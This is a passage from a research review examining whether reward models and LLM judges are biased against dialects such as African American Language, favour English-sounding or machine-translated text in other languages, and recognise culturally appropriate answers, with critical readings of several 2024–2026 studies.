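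The general preference may be partly a response to bad rewriting, because every AAL answer in this test came from the program. Its output includes "pussen" for "person", "uploat" for "upload" and "ufenize" for "euthanize". A classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL gave the preferred answers an average of 0.06 before rewriting and 0.10 after, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. The reward models may therefore have penalised strange spelling more than AAL itself. Testing mainstream answers with equally strange spelling would have helped to separate the two.

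### A newer test finds no consistent penalty

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both mainstream English and AAL. The models scored the same correct answer to both versions, so any gap in scores came from the dialect of the question.

Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant gap. Five scored the answer higher after the mainstream question, and three scored it higher after the AAL one. Dividing each reported t-statistic by the square root of 1,200 gives Cohen's d. The largest effect in favour of AAL is about 0.31. The largest in favour of mainstream English is about 0.42, slightly below the smallest effect for the program's rewriting in *Rejected Dialects*.

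The direction also varied with the type of problem:

| Problems | Average gap (positive favours the mainstream question) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These averages pool raw scores from models with very different scales, so the models with the widest scales have the most influence.

An AllenAI reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning had a gap of +0.41, while one built on the instruction-tuned version had a gap of −0.19. Yang concludes that instruction tuning reverses the bias. But this conclusion rests on one pair of models, and AllenAI's 70-billion-parameter model, also built on an instruction-tuned Llama, had a gap of +0.03.

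Erratic gaps are unsurprising because preference data doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. Rewording a question in AAL may raise or lower the scores of all its answers without changing which one scores highest. The test used only one answer per question, so it can't show whether this happened. If it did, the gap would matter mainly for filters with a fixed threshold, which could pass an answer for one user and block the same answer for another.

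### Why dialect words can score well on their own

Yang also scored single tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Each token was the complete answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word or subword. The dialect tokens averaged −4.19 and the mainstream tokens −4.74, a dialect advantage of 0.55 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations within a model.

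A reward model can favour these tokens and still give a lower score to an answer in dialect, because it scores the text as a whole instead of adding up scores for separate words. "Wanna" may be fine as a playful one-word reply but lower the score of an explanation of blood test results, where the model has learned to favour formal wording.

Much of what marks AAL can't appear in a list of tokens. For example, "What my partner iPhone PIN?" contains no word specific to AAL. Its dialect features are the missing "is" and the missing possessive ending, which leave no token to score.

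The two lists also differ in meaning. "Calculate" is a word from exam problems and an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Dialect tokens may therefore have some of their advantage because the mainstream tokens fit the question badly.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which text the researchers changed. *Rejected Dialects* translated the answers into AAL, and the reward models scored them lower. Yang changed only the questions. A reward model would produce both sets of results if it penalised AAL in answers but its scores didn't depend on how the user writes.

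The source of the AAL text also matters. All 17 reward models favoured mainstream English when a program had written the AAL versions, but the same models split on human-written pairs. The program's texts were chatbot answers and the human-written ones were tweets, so bad rewriting may not fully explain the difference.

Researchers studying other dialects have also criticised rule-based rewriting. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) had native linguists review grammar rules for nine national varieties of English, none of them AAL. Applying the rules directly produced exaggerated and often antiquated text, such as "Thou have any tips" for an Irish user.

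The tasks also differ. RewardBench includes chat and safety prompts, where tone can reasonably affect the score, while the correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on tone. Newer reward models might also be less biased, but no model appears in both studies, so the effect of age can't be separated from the other differences. Running the ten newer models on the 2,365 human-written pairs would help by keeping the texts the same.

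The newer study compared scores and did not have the models rank two answers, so it did not test for the accuracy loss reported in *Rejected Dialects*. Its results do not contradict that finding.

### Preference training and prestige

A third study, *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed ten open model families through their training stages to see how preference training affects policies. Native speakers put 287 everyday requests into six varieties of English, including British English, AAL and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

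Preference training made the replies more standard for nearly everyone. The researchers measured how far replies follow the user's variety, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the replies differ as much as the requests do). For British spelling, the language model OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 before any chat training and 0.058 after preference training. For AAL, it started at only 0.022 and fell to almost zero. When explicitly asked, the model could still write AAL, using AAL features at up to 57% of their rate in authentic text.

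To see what the training favoured, Kou and colleagues took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in mainstream English, and measured how much the preference stage changed the probability of each. This change acts as an implicit reward. They then calculated

matching bonus = advantage of the dialect reply after a dialect request − its advantage after a mainstream request

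The same two replies appear on both sides of the comparison, so awkward writing in the dialect reply lowers both advantages and its effect largely cancels out. The mirroring test in *Rejected Dialects* does not cancel this effect when each condition is read separately.

For AAL, the bonus was negative in nine of the ten families, so the training discouraged an AAL reply more when the user had written in AAL. After the researchers adjusted for reply length and for how probable each reply had been beforehand, the bonus was higher for matching British or Australian spelling than for matching AAL or Singlish in all ten families. Without the adjustment, the difference was reversed in one family. In the preplanned analysis, the difference had the same direction in nine families but was clear in only two.

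Prestige could explain why British spelling fares better than AAL grammar, but spelling changes also depart less from mainstream English than grammar changes do. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) separates prestige from the speaker's identity. In a housing context, ten language models linked AAL and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives. They didn't consistently do so for Nigerian Standard English, which also signals a Nigerian speaker but carries prestige in Nigeria. The models were judging the writer, so these results don't show how a reward model would score an answer.

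### Arabic and German dialects

Arabic speakers commonly use a regional dialect in conversation and Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing. Language models tend to answer dialect prompts in standard Arabic. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) looked for a cause inside the models and found no sign that they organise 25 dialects around standard Arabic. The paper suggests other, untested causes, including the large share of standard Arabic in training data, its more regular spelling, and preferences learned through RLHF.

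In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), language models answered the same questions less accurately in every dialect tested than in Modern Standard Arabic. A reward model built on one of them might also misjudge dialect answers because of weaker comprehension, even if it has no preference for the standard.

Studies of German and Arabic compare dialect with altered or ungrammatical text, a control that the reward model studies lack. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) examined which traits models associate with a text's writer. It compared dialect with standard German in which a program had altered about half the words. The larger models were more biased against dialect than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness, so they weren't just reacting to unfamiliar spelling. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared two Egyptian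 varieties with deliberately ungrammatical text. A model that doesn't consistently prefer the less prestigious variety to the ungrammatical text is treating that variety as broken Arabic. Researchers could have a reward model score the same three versions of an answer.

### Should an assistant answer in the user's dialect?

Reward models that favour mainstream answers are only at fault if AAL speakers would prefer different ones. *Rejected Dialects* argues that steering every conversation towards mainstream English treats AAL as deficient and its speakers as peripheral. AAL speakers already report frustration at having to change how they talk for machines to understand them. But the paper also warns of cultural appropriation, and that models that understand AAL better could make it easier to monitor people who are already vulnerable.

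Speakers themselves often prefer mainstream answers. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAL speakers answered hard factual questions about short videos using suggestions from two simulated assistants, one of which used AAL. Participants clearly preferred the mainstream assistant (d = 0.44). They also trusted it slightly more (0.19) and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (0.12).

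Their reasons varied. One participant said that the AAL assistant "sounds like a joke and not natural", while another said its answers "felt more like me talking". Some objected to an AI using AAL at all, particularly if the people who programmed it weren't Black. The result may not extend to casual conversation, because GPT-4 wrote the AAL phrases and factual questions may call for a neutral tone. *Rejected Dialects* reports that AAL speakers in *Finding A Voice* (2025) also rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role.

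*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven uses of AI. Most answers favoured either mainstream English or an option to switch, but preferences varied by use. Respondents wanted mainstream English for email, but were more willing to let a system detect and match their variety of English in text messages.

Black American annotators generally didn't find AAL written by language models mocking or offensive. The exception was Llama 3's imitation of tweets, which they found slightly mocking. They also thought the models' AAL contained more dialect features than the speech of real people. On a scale from −2 to 2 for the presence of AAL features, GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews averaged 1.18, while the speakers' own words averaged 0.18.

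Speakers of other dialects also distinguish between being understood and being imitated. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages and found that they were keener on tools that accept dialect, especially spoken dialect, than on tools that produce it. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues thought a model should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's catalogued grammatical features in its own answers. For Arabic, *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) suggests that the same person may want the standard language, the local variety, or English or French depending on the situation, and calls for research into what speakers want.

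So a reward model that favours a mainstream English answer to a factual question asked in AAL may well match most AAL speakers' preferences. It would go against those preferences if it also gave lower scores to AAL answers that users had asked for, but none of these studies tested whether reward models do this.

Misreading an AAL question is harder to defend, because even users who want mainstream answers need the model to understand them. *Rejected Dialects* rewrote the questions and answers together, so its accuracy loss doesn't show how often reward models misread the questions. A cleaner test would have an AAL speaker rewrite only the question, then have the reward model choose between two mainstream answers. If it chose the worse answer more often than with the mainstream question, the cause would have to be how it read the question.

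## Do English-trained reward models prefer English-sounding text in other languages?

Reward models trained on English preferences can rank answers in several other languages well. Little is known about whether they also favour text that sounds English. The closest studies tested LLM judges, and the results depend heavily on the judge and the language.

Text can be grammatical in another language and still sound English. "I met my friend yesterday" is 昨日、友達に会いました in natural Japanese, with no word for "I" or "my". A version that keeps both words, 私は昨日、私の友達に会いました, is correct but reads like a translation. Whole answers can also sound English, for instance if they open with a translated "Great question!" and use bullet points where a local writer would use paragraphs.

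The worry about English-trained reward models is a chain of three claims:

1. English-speaking annotators' choices teach a reward model to favour a certain style.
2. The reward model handles different languages in a similar way internally, so it favours the same style in Japanese.
3. A policy trained with this reward model learns to write Japanese in an English manner.

There is good evidence that English data can teach a reward model to prefer a style. For example, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English votes was much more easily swayed by detail than the one trained on its multilingual votes. There is also good evidence that a general ability to rank answers carries over to other languages, but the main studies of this didn't measure style separately or check whether the policies they trained produced English-sounding text.

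### The ability to rank answers carries over

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained small classifier reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs. They then machine-translated the pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese and trained a separate reward model on each translation. They tested the models on RewardBench, translated into the same four languages.

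The English-trained models had the higher average accuracy in all four languages. The paper puts the typical gain at 3 to 4%. This table shows how many points the English-trained model gained over the one trained in the target language, first for models built on Llama 3.2 3B and then for those built on Qwen 2.5 3B:

| Test language | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
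| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 | +4.3 / +2.6 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 | +6.0 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 | +4.3 / +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 | +4.6 / +2.8 |

Much of the gain comes from the Reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. Without it, English training would have lowered the Chinese averages by 2.8 and 1.8 points. In Chinese Chat, where wording matters most, the English-trained Llama model picked the better answer only 54.7% of the time, close to chance.

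The poor Chinese result is some evidence against the idea that English preferences carry over intact. The test's labels come from the English original, so a reward model that applied English preferences to Chinese chat should have done well. Either those preferences carried over badly to Chinese, or something else about the Chinese answers caused the errors.

The comparison also provides little evidence about whether English preferences suit Chinese readers better than Chinese readers' own preferences would. The "Chinese" reward models learned from machine translations of the English pairs, with the same labels, so both kinds of model learned from the same choices. The result shows that English text was better training material than its machine translation.

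### Why English training may do less damage

Hong and colleagues suggest that the language models underneath already represent many languages well, and that training on English disturbs this the least. To test the idea, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its internal state at the end of each version. An internal state is a long list of numbers. They then calculated how far the five lists point in the same direction:

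share = largest singular value / sum of the five singular values

The singular values measure how strongly the lists extend in each of five independent directions. The share is 1 if the lists are all multiples of one another, and 0.2 if they are equally long and completely unrelated. A rise during training means the model distinguishes less between the languages.

The English-trained models stayed closest to their starting models, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest, towards treating all five languages alike. Training in the target languages also changed the Llama models more than the Qwen models, and the Llama models had more accuracy to gain from switching to English. This fits the explanation, but a pattern across two base models is weak support.

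The explanation accounts for abilities better than stylistic preferences. A classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state. If added detail changes those numbers in the same way in English and Korean, weights that learned to reward detail in English will also reward it in Korean. The measure describes the internal state as a whole, so it can't show whether this happens for detail or any other feature of style.

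### Better policies, but in what style?

The English-trained reward model also improved policies. Hong and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy directly on those pairs. With the English-trained reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by 9.5% on average across the four languages.

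That gain is measured against the untrained policy. Policies trained with target-language reward models did about as well, and the policy trained with the English reward model was no more than 1.5% behind them in any language. An LLM judge decided the wins by comparing each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. If the judge also favors English-sounding text, a policy that adopted that style would score higher.

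More recent results also support using English-trained reward models. In *CroCo*, a reward model trained only on English preference data scored 64 answers per prompt in each of seven European languages. Policies trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers beat their starting models in all seven languages according to one LLM judge, with length-adjusted win rates of 53.8% to 66.3%. Gains were smaller under a second judge, and the smaller policy did slightly worse than its starting model in Danish and English.

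The reward model also didn't favour answers written in English. When the training pairs mixed languages, each language supplied preferred and rejected answers at similar rates. But the model could still have favoured Danish answers that read like translated English, and the study had no human evaluation that might have caught this.

Native speakers could check this by comparing the policy's answers from before and after training, without knowing which are which, and marking which sound more natural. A single win rate would not show that a policy had become better at following instructions but worse at writing natural Danish.

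### What a translated benchmark can't detect

A translated benchmark keeps the structure of the English answers and the labels given to them. If English-speaking annotators preferred an answer because it got to the point quickly, a reward model is scored as correct for preferring its Korean translation, regardless of which answer Korean readers would prefer. High accuracy may therefore show that a reward model understands Korean, that it applies English norms to Korean, or both.

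A preference for translated wording is even harder to detect because both answers in each pair are translations, so neither has an advantage from sounding more natural.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* trained policies with 17 reward models and tested them on questions about different cultures. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained over 60%. A cultural benchmark should predict cultural tasks better, but the weak link with M-RewardBench is still some evidence that translated benchmarks miss things that matter for these tasks.

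### Machine-translated text against human text

In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (March 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer translated wording to natural wording. They made a second version of each human-written text by back-translation, in which a program translates the text into another language and back again. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%.

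A judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The team kept only the pairs where it made the same choice both times, and calculated

bias severity = pairs where it chose the machine version / pairs where it chose consistently

GPT-4o's severity was low in languages with plenty of text and much higher in low-resource ones. The paper concludes that judges systematically favour machine-translated text, but the more detailed results call for a weaker conclusion. They come from a harder version of the test, in which the machine version also contains an error, so a good judge should never choose it. Aya is a set of open-ended questions and Belebele is a reading-comprehension dataset:

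| Test and languages | Base judge | After ordinary judge training | After the paper's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, high-resource | 9.1% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Aya, medium-resource | 11.1% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Aya, low-resource | 27.2% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Belebele, high-resource | 8.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Belebele, medium-resource | 9.1% | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| Belebele, low-resource | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.7% |

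A judge with no preference would have a severity of 50%. Every figure here is below that, so the judges usually chose the human version. The base judge's highest severity for a single language was 47.2%, in Yoruba. That is a serious failure, since the chosen answers were wrong, but a judge that couldn't read Yoruba and guessed would score about the same. The rise in low-resource languages may therefore reflect poor comprehension as much as a preference for translated text.

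The table may also mostly measure how well judges spot mistakes, if the rest of the data resembles the printed examples. In those from Aya and a set of news summaries, the flawed answer is the human text with a few words changed, and it has no translated wording. One human answer about cooking oil advises people to limit how much they eat to avoid too much fat, while the flawed copy advises limiting it "to promote fat intake". A judge that chose the copy would have missed the error, but its choice would not show which wording it prefers.

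"Machine-translated" isn't quite the same as "English-sounding" either. In the error-free version of the cooking-oil example, the machine text uses 乃, a literary word for "is", where the human text uses the everyday 是. This makes the machine text stiff, but not English-sounding. Some of the human texts are also translations done by people, which may carry traces of English.

### Closeness to English and predictability

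Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose two reasons why a judge might choose the machine version, and a measure for each. One is that the judge's internal state for the machine text is closer to its typical state for English. They calculated the similarity between the two at every layer of the model, took the average, and compared the versions:

alignment gap = closeness of human text to English − closeness of machine text to English

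A negative gap means the machine version is closer to English. Judges chose the machine version more often when the gap was low, as the explanation predicts. But an appendix describes the measure differently and reports the opposite direction, so this result needs confirming.

The other measure is how easily a model can predict the text from an English translation of it. A text that follows the English closely is easy to predict. The team divided the machine version's average surprise per token by the human version's, so a ratio below 1 means the machine version is more predictable. The ratio tended to be lower when judges chose the machine version.

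Both measures helped predict the judges' choices, but neither shows what caused them. Machine translation programs tend to pick common words, so a judge that preferred common words would produce the same pattern even if it had no preference for English-sounding text.

Language models seem to assign higher probability to machine translations than to human ones, even when they aren't judging text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) compared machine and human translations of the same sentences into Swedish. Most models gave the machine version the higher probability in the majority of cases, although larger models in the same family tended to favour it less. If judges favour probable text, this could be the source of a preference for translationese.

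### Training a judge to ignore traces of translation

The paper's correction, DIBJudge, tries to keep traces of translation out of the information that the judge uses. A small language model turns each text into two sets of numbers. The judge reaches its verdict from the judging set alone. The other set, the bias set, soaks up traces of translation during training and has no use afterwards. Training lowers a total of four penalties:

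total = wrong verdicts + β × information in the judging set + γ × traces missing from the bias set + λ × overlap between the sets

The β term pushes the judging set to keep only the information needed for the verdict. The γ term trains the bias set to match texts with their back-translations and to estimate how probable a text is, two side tasks that correspond to the two proposed causes. The λ term penalises correlations between the two sets, so whatever the bias set has captured tends to drop out of the judging set.

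Both side tasks seem to reduce severity, which in one comparison was 42.1% with neither, 31.2% with only the matching task, 27.9% with only the probability task and 14.7% with both. The correction didn't reduce accuracy, at least on translated pairs. The corrected 8-billion-parameter judge scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for mR3, which has the same base model and training data.

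The method worked least well in low-resource languages, where the bias was worst. Compared with ordinary judge training, it cut the severity of the bias by about 84% in Belebele's high-resource languages but only 17% in its low-resource ones. On Aya, the cuts were 58% and 38%. This is another hint that poor comprehension is part of the problem, because removing traces of translation doesn't help a judge understand a language it reads badly, such as Khmer.

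### When one answer is in English and the other isn't

A judge might also favour answers written in English. In January 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with seven LLM judges, including GPT-5.1, and exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. In the main test, one answer was in English and the other in another language, such as Swahili. The researchers told the judges to ignore the language of the answers.

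The two answers weren't equivalent, so the preference for English has to come from swapping the languages:

preference for English = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language

If a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when that answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 20 points. A judge that ignored language would have a preference of about 0.

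When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, preferences varied by judge. Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English nearly every time, while M-Prometheus 14B, which was specially trained as a multilingual judge, nearly always favoured the answer in the question's language. The older Prometheus 2's preference depended on the language.

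Some of this behaviour is reasonable, even though the instructions forbade it. People who ask a question in English usually want an answer in English, and a judge may have learned that pattern so strongly that it follows it even when instructed not to. Aya's preference is harder to justify because it favoured English even when the question was in Swahili or Korean.

A judge could also appear to prefer English because it understands English better. Suppose it can recognise a right answer in a language it reads well, but can't always spot a wrong one. It will choose a right English answer over a wrong Swahili one, but it may also choose a plausible wrong English answer over a right Swahili one that it can't follow.

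Zhou, Luo and colleagues also checked whether the judges simply chose the more predictable answer. For M-Prometheus, predictability correlated only weakly with the strength of its preference (about 0.3 to 0.4), explaining 9 to 16% of the variation. Adding language as a predictor improved the prediction of preference strength, a lot for Yoruba and only slightly for Chinese. Their measure of predictability is noisy, which would make language look more important than it is.

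A language's similarity to English may affect judges' accuracy, apart from the amount of training text in that language. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were more accurate in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, although the web has more text in either of those languages than in Italian. Italian shares a script and a lot of vocabulary with English, so a judge can apply what it learned from English.

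### How English can score lowest and still win

These results can be consistent with the finding that reward models give English the lowest scores, because Zhou, Resck and colleagues compared whole conversations, each in a single language, rather than rival answers to the same question.

An invented reward model shows how both can be true:

| | English answer | Greek answer |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 2.0 | 1.0 |
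| Greek question | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The all-English conversation scores 2.0, lower than the all-Greek one at 3.0, but the English answer scores higher than the Greek one whichever language the question is in. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the English answer would win 73% of the time after the English question and 55% after the Greek one.

Translating a question can raise or lower the scores of all its answers together, because preference data doesn't determine the overall level of those scores. This shift affects comparisons between whole conversations but cancels out when comparing two answers to the same question.

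Studies that score one answer at a time still disagree on the direction of the bias. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several, including Fu and Liu's, in which LLM judges gave *lower* scores in low-resource languages. The direction may depend on how good the answers are. A judge with a weak grasp of a language would miss both merits and flaws, so it would score good answers too low and bad ones too high.

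### From judges to trained reward models

A judge that picks between two answers reads them together, while a classifier reward model scores each on its own. A preference that depends on seeing an English text beside a Swahili one might therefore never show up in a classifier. But both are built on language models and could inherit any preference those models already had.

The translationese results suggest such a shared source. Ordinary judge training barely changed the severity, which went from 27.2% to 26.6% in Aya's low-resource languages. If that severity reflects a preference for translated wording, the preference was already in the base model and didn't come from English-speaking annotators. Collecting preferences from native speakers might then do little to remove it, unless the answers they compared differed in how natural they sounded.

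Direct evidence on trained reward models is limited. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reports that two classifiers leaned towards English answers, while the better reward models were more consistent across languages. In a related test, translating the answer changed the weaker models' scores more than changing its cultural content did. A preference for English may therefore be partly a sign of a weak reward model, and could fade as reward models improve.

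Within a single language, trained reward models may also favour predictable text. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that chat answers in the same language mostly scored lower when they had higher total surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the underlying language model. The pattern between languages was the reverse. However, total surprisal also rises with length, so the low scores could be a penalty for long answers.

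None of these studies used a trained reward model to score natural and translated versions of the same answer. The error-free pairs that Zhang, Chen and colleagues made could be used for this comparison. Two reward models built on the same language model, one trained on English preferences and one on native speakers' preferences, would score both versions in each language. If only the English-trained model scored the translated version higher, its preference data would be the likely cause. If both scored it higher by the same amount, the cause would more likely be the language model they share.

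## Can reward models tell what is appropriate in a given culture?

On the main test of this ability, the best evaluator picks the culturally appropriate answer out of four about 76% of the time. That score shows the evaluator has learned many facts about national customs. The test is weaker evidence that the evaluator can judge what people in a country would find appropriate, because language models helped write the questions and answers, and one language sometimes stands for several countries.

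Someone who asks in Spanish how much to tip needs a different answer in Mexico than in Spain, but the answer for Mexico is the same if they ask in English. A reward model could therefore handle Spanish perfectly and still score the wrong answer higher. Most studies change the culture and the language together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in scores.

### A benchmark of ten cultures

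*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces the Cultural Awareness Reward Modeling Benchmark (CARB), which has 8,576 questions in ten languages. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Domain | Questions | Source | What the right answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2,080 | Collections of facts about customs | Describes the custom correctly |
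| Values | 2,496 | The World Values Survey, an international opinion poll | Expresses the view that the survey recorded for the country |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of toxic messages | Declines to join in |
| Linguistics | 2,000 | Idioms and proverbs | Uses the expression correctly |

To create wrong answers about customs and values, the researchers gave language models reference material from another culture. A model answering a question about China might receive American material on the same topic. In one example, the right answer is that tipping is demeaning in Chinese culture because superiors do it to inferiors, and the wrong answer is that tipping is a common way to recognise good service in China. Both answers are fluent. Right and wrong answers have similar lengths across the benchmark, so a simple length bias shouldn't decide the result.

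### Classifiers do best in English

These are the scores of the two best LLM judges, which the researchers call generative reward models, and two of the best classifiers:

| Evaluator | Type | Average | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | LLM judge | 76.5% | 71.5% | 81.4% | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 75.9% | 71.5% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 70.4% |
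| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 73.0% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 69.9% | 67.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 71.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

The Skywork classifier beats Qwen3-235B in English and trails it in all nine other languages. That would make sense if classifiers had learned cultural judgement mainly from English preferences.

But the researchers trace the classifiers' lead in English to the linguistics domain, and their example suggests another cause. The task is to choose the most appropriate way to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The right answer expresses thanks, regret and good wishes in 30 words. The wrong answers have 25 and 16 words, and the shorter one ends "Have fun tonight!" The researchers say judges failed to notice how much better the right answer was. Many English speakers would find the 16-word reply polite among colleagues,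 so a classifier could get this question right simply by favouring length or formality.

Nearly all the evaluators score around 80% on safety. Values are the hardest domain, partly because of how the benchmark defines a right answer. One question asks the model to play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, whether science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The right answer gives about 8, the figure recorded for Japan from 1,353 people. Two of the wrong answers give 1, and the third gives no number but complains about modern life, a view a real Japanese person could easily hold. The reward model has to recognise the typical opinion, which is different from recognising an appropriate one.

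Scores in different languages aren't comparable, because each language has its own questions. The researchers link low scores to a shortage of training text, but Qwen3-235B's three lowest scores are in Arabic, English and Spanish. These languages have twice as many values questions as the others (39% of their questions, compared with 24%). Values is the hardest domain, so it lowers these three scores most if the average weights each domain by its number of questions.

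### Do the scores depend on the facts?

A reward model might favour an answer about China because it gets a custom right, or because it mentions China and is in Chinese. To separate these possibilities, the CARB researchers took 100 questions about customs in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and changed the right answers in four ways. One original answer says that Chinese people value collectivism, group harmony and family ties. The changes were:

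- replacing the facts, so that Chinese people value individualism and personal space
- removing the culture's name, so that "Chinese people" becomes "people"
- translating the answer into Spanish
- rephrasing it in Chinese

Only the change of fact makes the answer wrong, so it should affect the score most. It did for the best of the five classifiers tested and for the best two of the five LLM judges. For the weaker models, surface changes affected the score more.

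Some of those reactions are reasonable. A Spanish reply to a Chinese question is usually a mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that reward models learn from data in which the question and answer share a language. Removing the culture's name also makes the answer less clear. Rephrasing, the cleanest control, had the smallest effect, so the weaker models' main problem may be the language of the answer rather than its wording.

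The results for LLM judges are also less direct, because the researchers measured the probability each judge assigned to the answer instead of asking for a rating. On questions about customs, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the verdicts the judges gave when prompted. Translating a text can change its probability a lot even if the judge would rate both versions equally.

### Changing only the language of the answer

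As mentioned earlier, the researchers also scored answers in ten languages while keeping each question in its original one. For each classifier, they calculated

consistency = e^(−k × |score in another language − score in the question's language|)

where k is a constant. The result is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Consistency was low for most combinations of classifier and question language. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent when the questions were in Chinese, and the researchers describe it as biased towards Chinese. They describe two others, built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, as biased towards English. They hypothesize that each model is biased towards the language most common in its base model's pretraining text.

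This consistency measure can't show which language scores higher, because it ignores the sign of the difference. High consistency with Chinese questions means the model scored translated answers almost the same as Chinese ones. A model that strongly favoured Chinese answers would have low consistency on those questions. So the result may mean that the model works best with Chinese questions, not that it prefers Chinese answers. The same caution applies to the two models said to lean towards English.

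The pretraining hypothesis remains untested because the three models also differ in preference data and size. A better comparison would use two Skywork-Reward-V2 models of the same size, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, because they share a training recipe.

### Does a high score lead to a better policy?

A benchmark is most useful to developers if it predicts which reward model will produce the best policy. The researchers had 20 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from four small language models to questions in three tests of cultural or regional knowledge, then scored the chosen answers. The reward models' ranking on this task had an average correlation of 0.66 with their ranking on CARB, but only 0.27 with their ranking on M-RewardBench, the translated general benchmark.

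CARB was also the much better predictor in the experiment described earlier, in which they trained policies with 17 reward models.

The contrast between CARB and M-RewardBench is probably smaller than it looks. One of the 17 reward models has a recorded M-RewardBench accuracy of 31%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Without that model, M-RewardBench explains 35% of the variation on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, up from 2%, while CARB still explains 67%.

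The best-of-16 results have a similar problem, because the two benchmarks' tables give different results for the same policies. For example, the answers that one Skywork model picked from Gemma 2 9B rank 7th of 20 on BLEnD in CARB's table but last in M-RewardBench's. Using CARB's table results for both benchmarks raises M-RewardBench's average correlation to about 0.49. CARB is still the better predictor of cultural quality, but M-RewardBench is much more informative than the paper concludes.

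GPT-4o helped build CARB and also scored the policies' open-ended answers. Some of CARB's advantage could therefore come from how GPT-4o rates cultural appropriateness.

### When nobody states the custom

CARB's questions often ask about a custom directly, but in everyday life people have to notice that a custom applies. For *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote social situations from 19 cultures that imply a norm without stating it. They had reward models choose among 16 answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was shown the norm, rated the chosen answers from 1 to 5.

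Seven strong general reward models gave little or no help in choosing culturally appropriate answers. On one benchmark, they averaged between 3.60 and 3.83, compared with 3.60 for random choice. On a second benchmark, CultureForest, all seven did slightly worse than random choice (54.5 to 56.2, compared with 56.9).

The team's own 4-billion-parameter reward model, trained on pairs about cultural situations, reached 3.92 and 60.2. The first score may be inflated, because an automatic evaluator also supplied the model's training preferences. On CultureForest, the fairer test, the gain over random choice is about three points.

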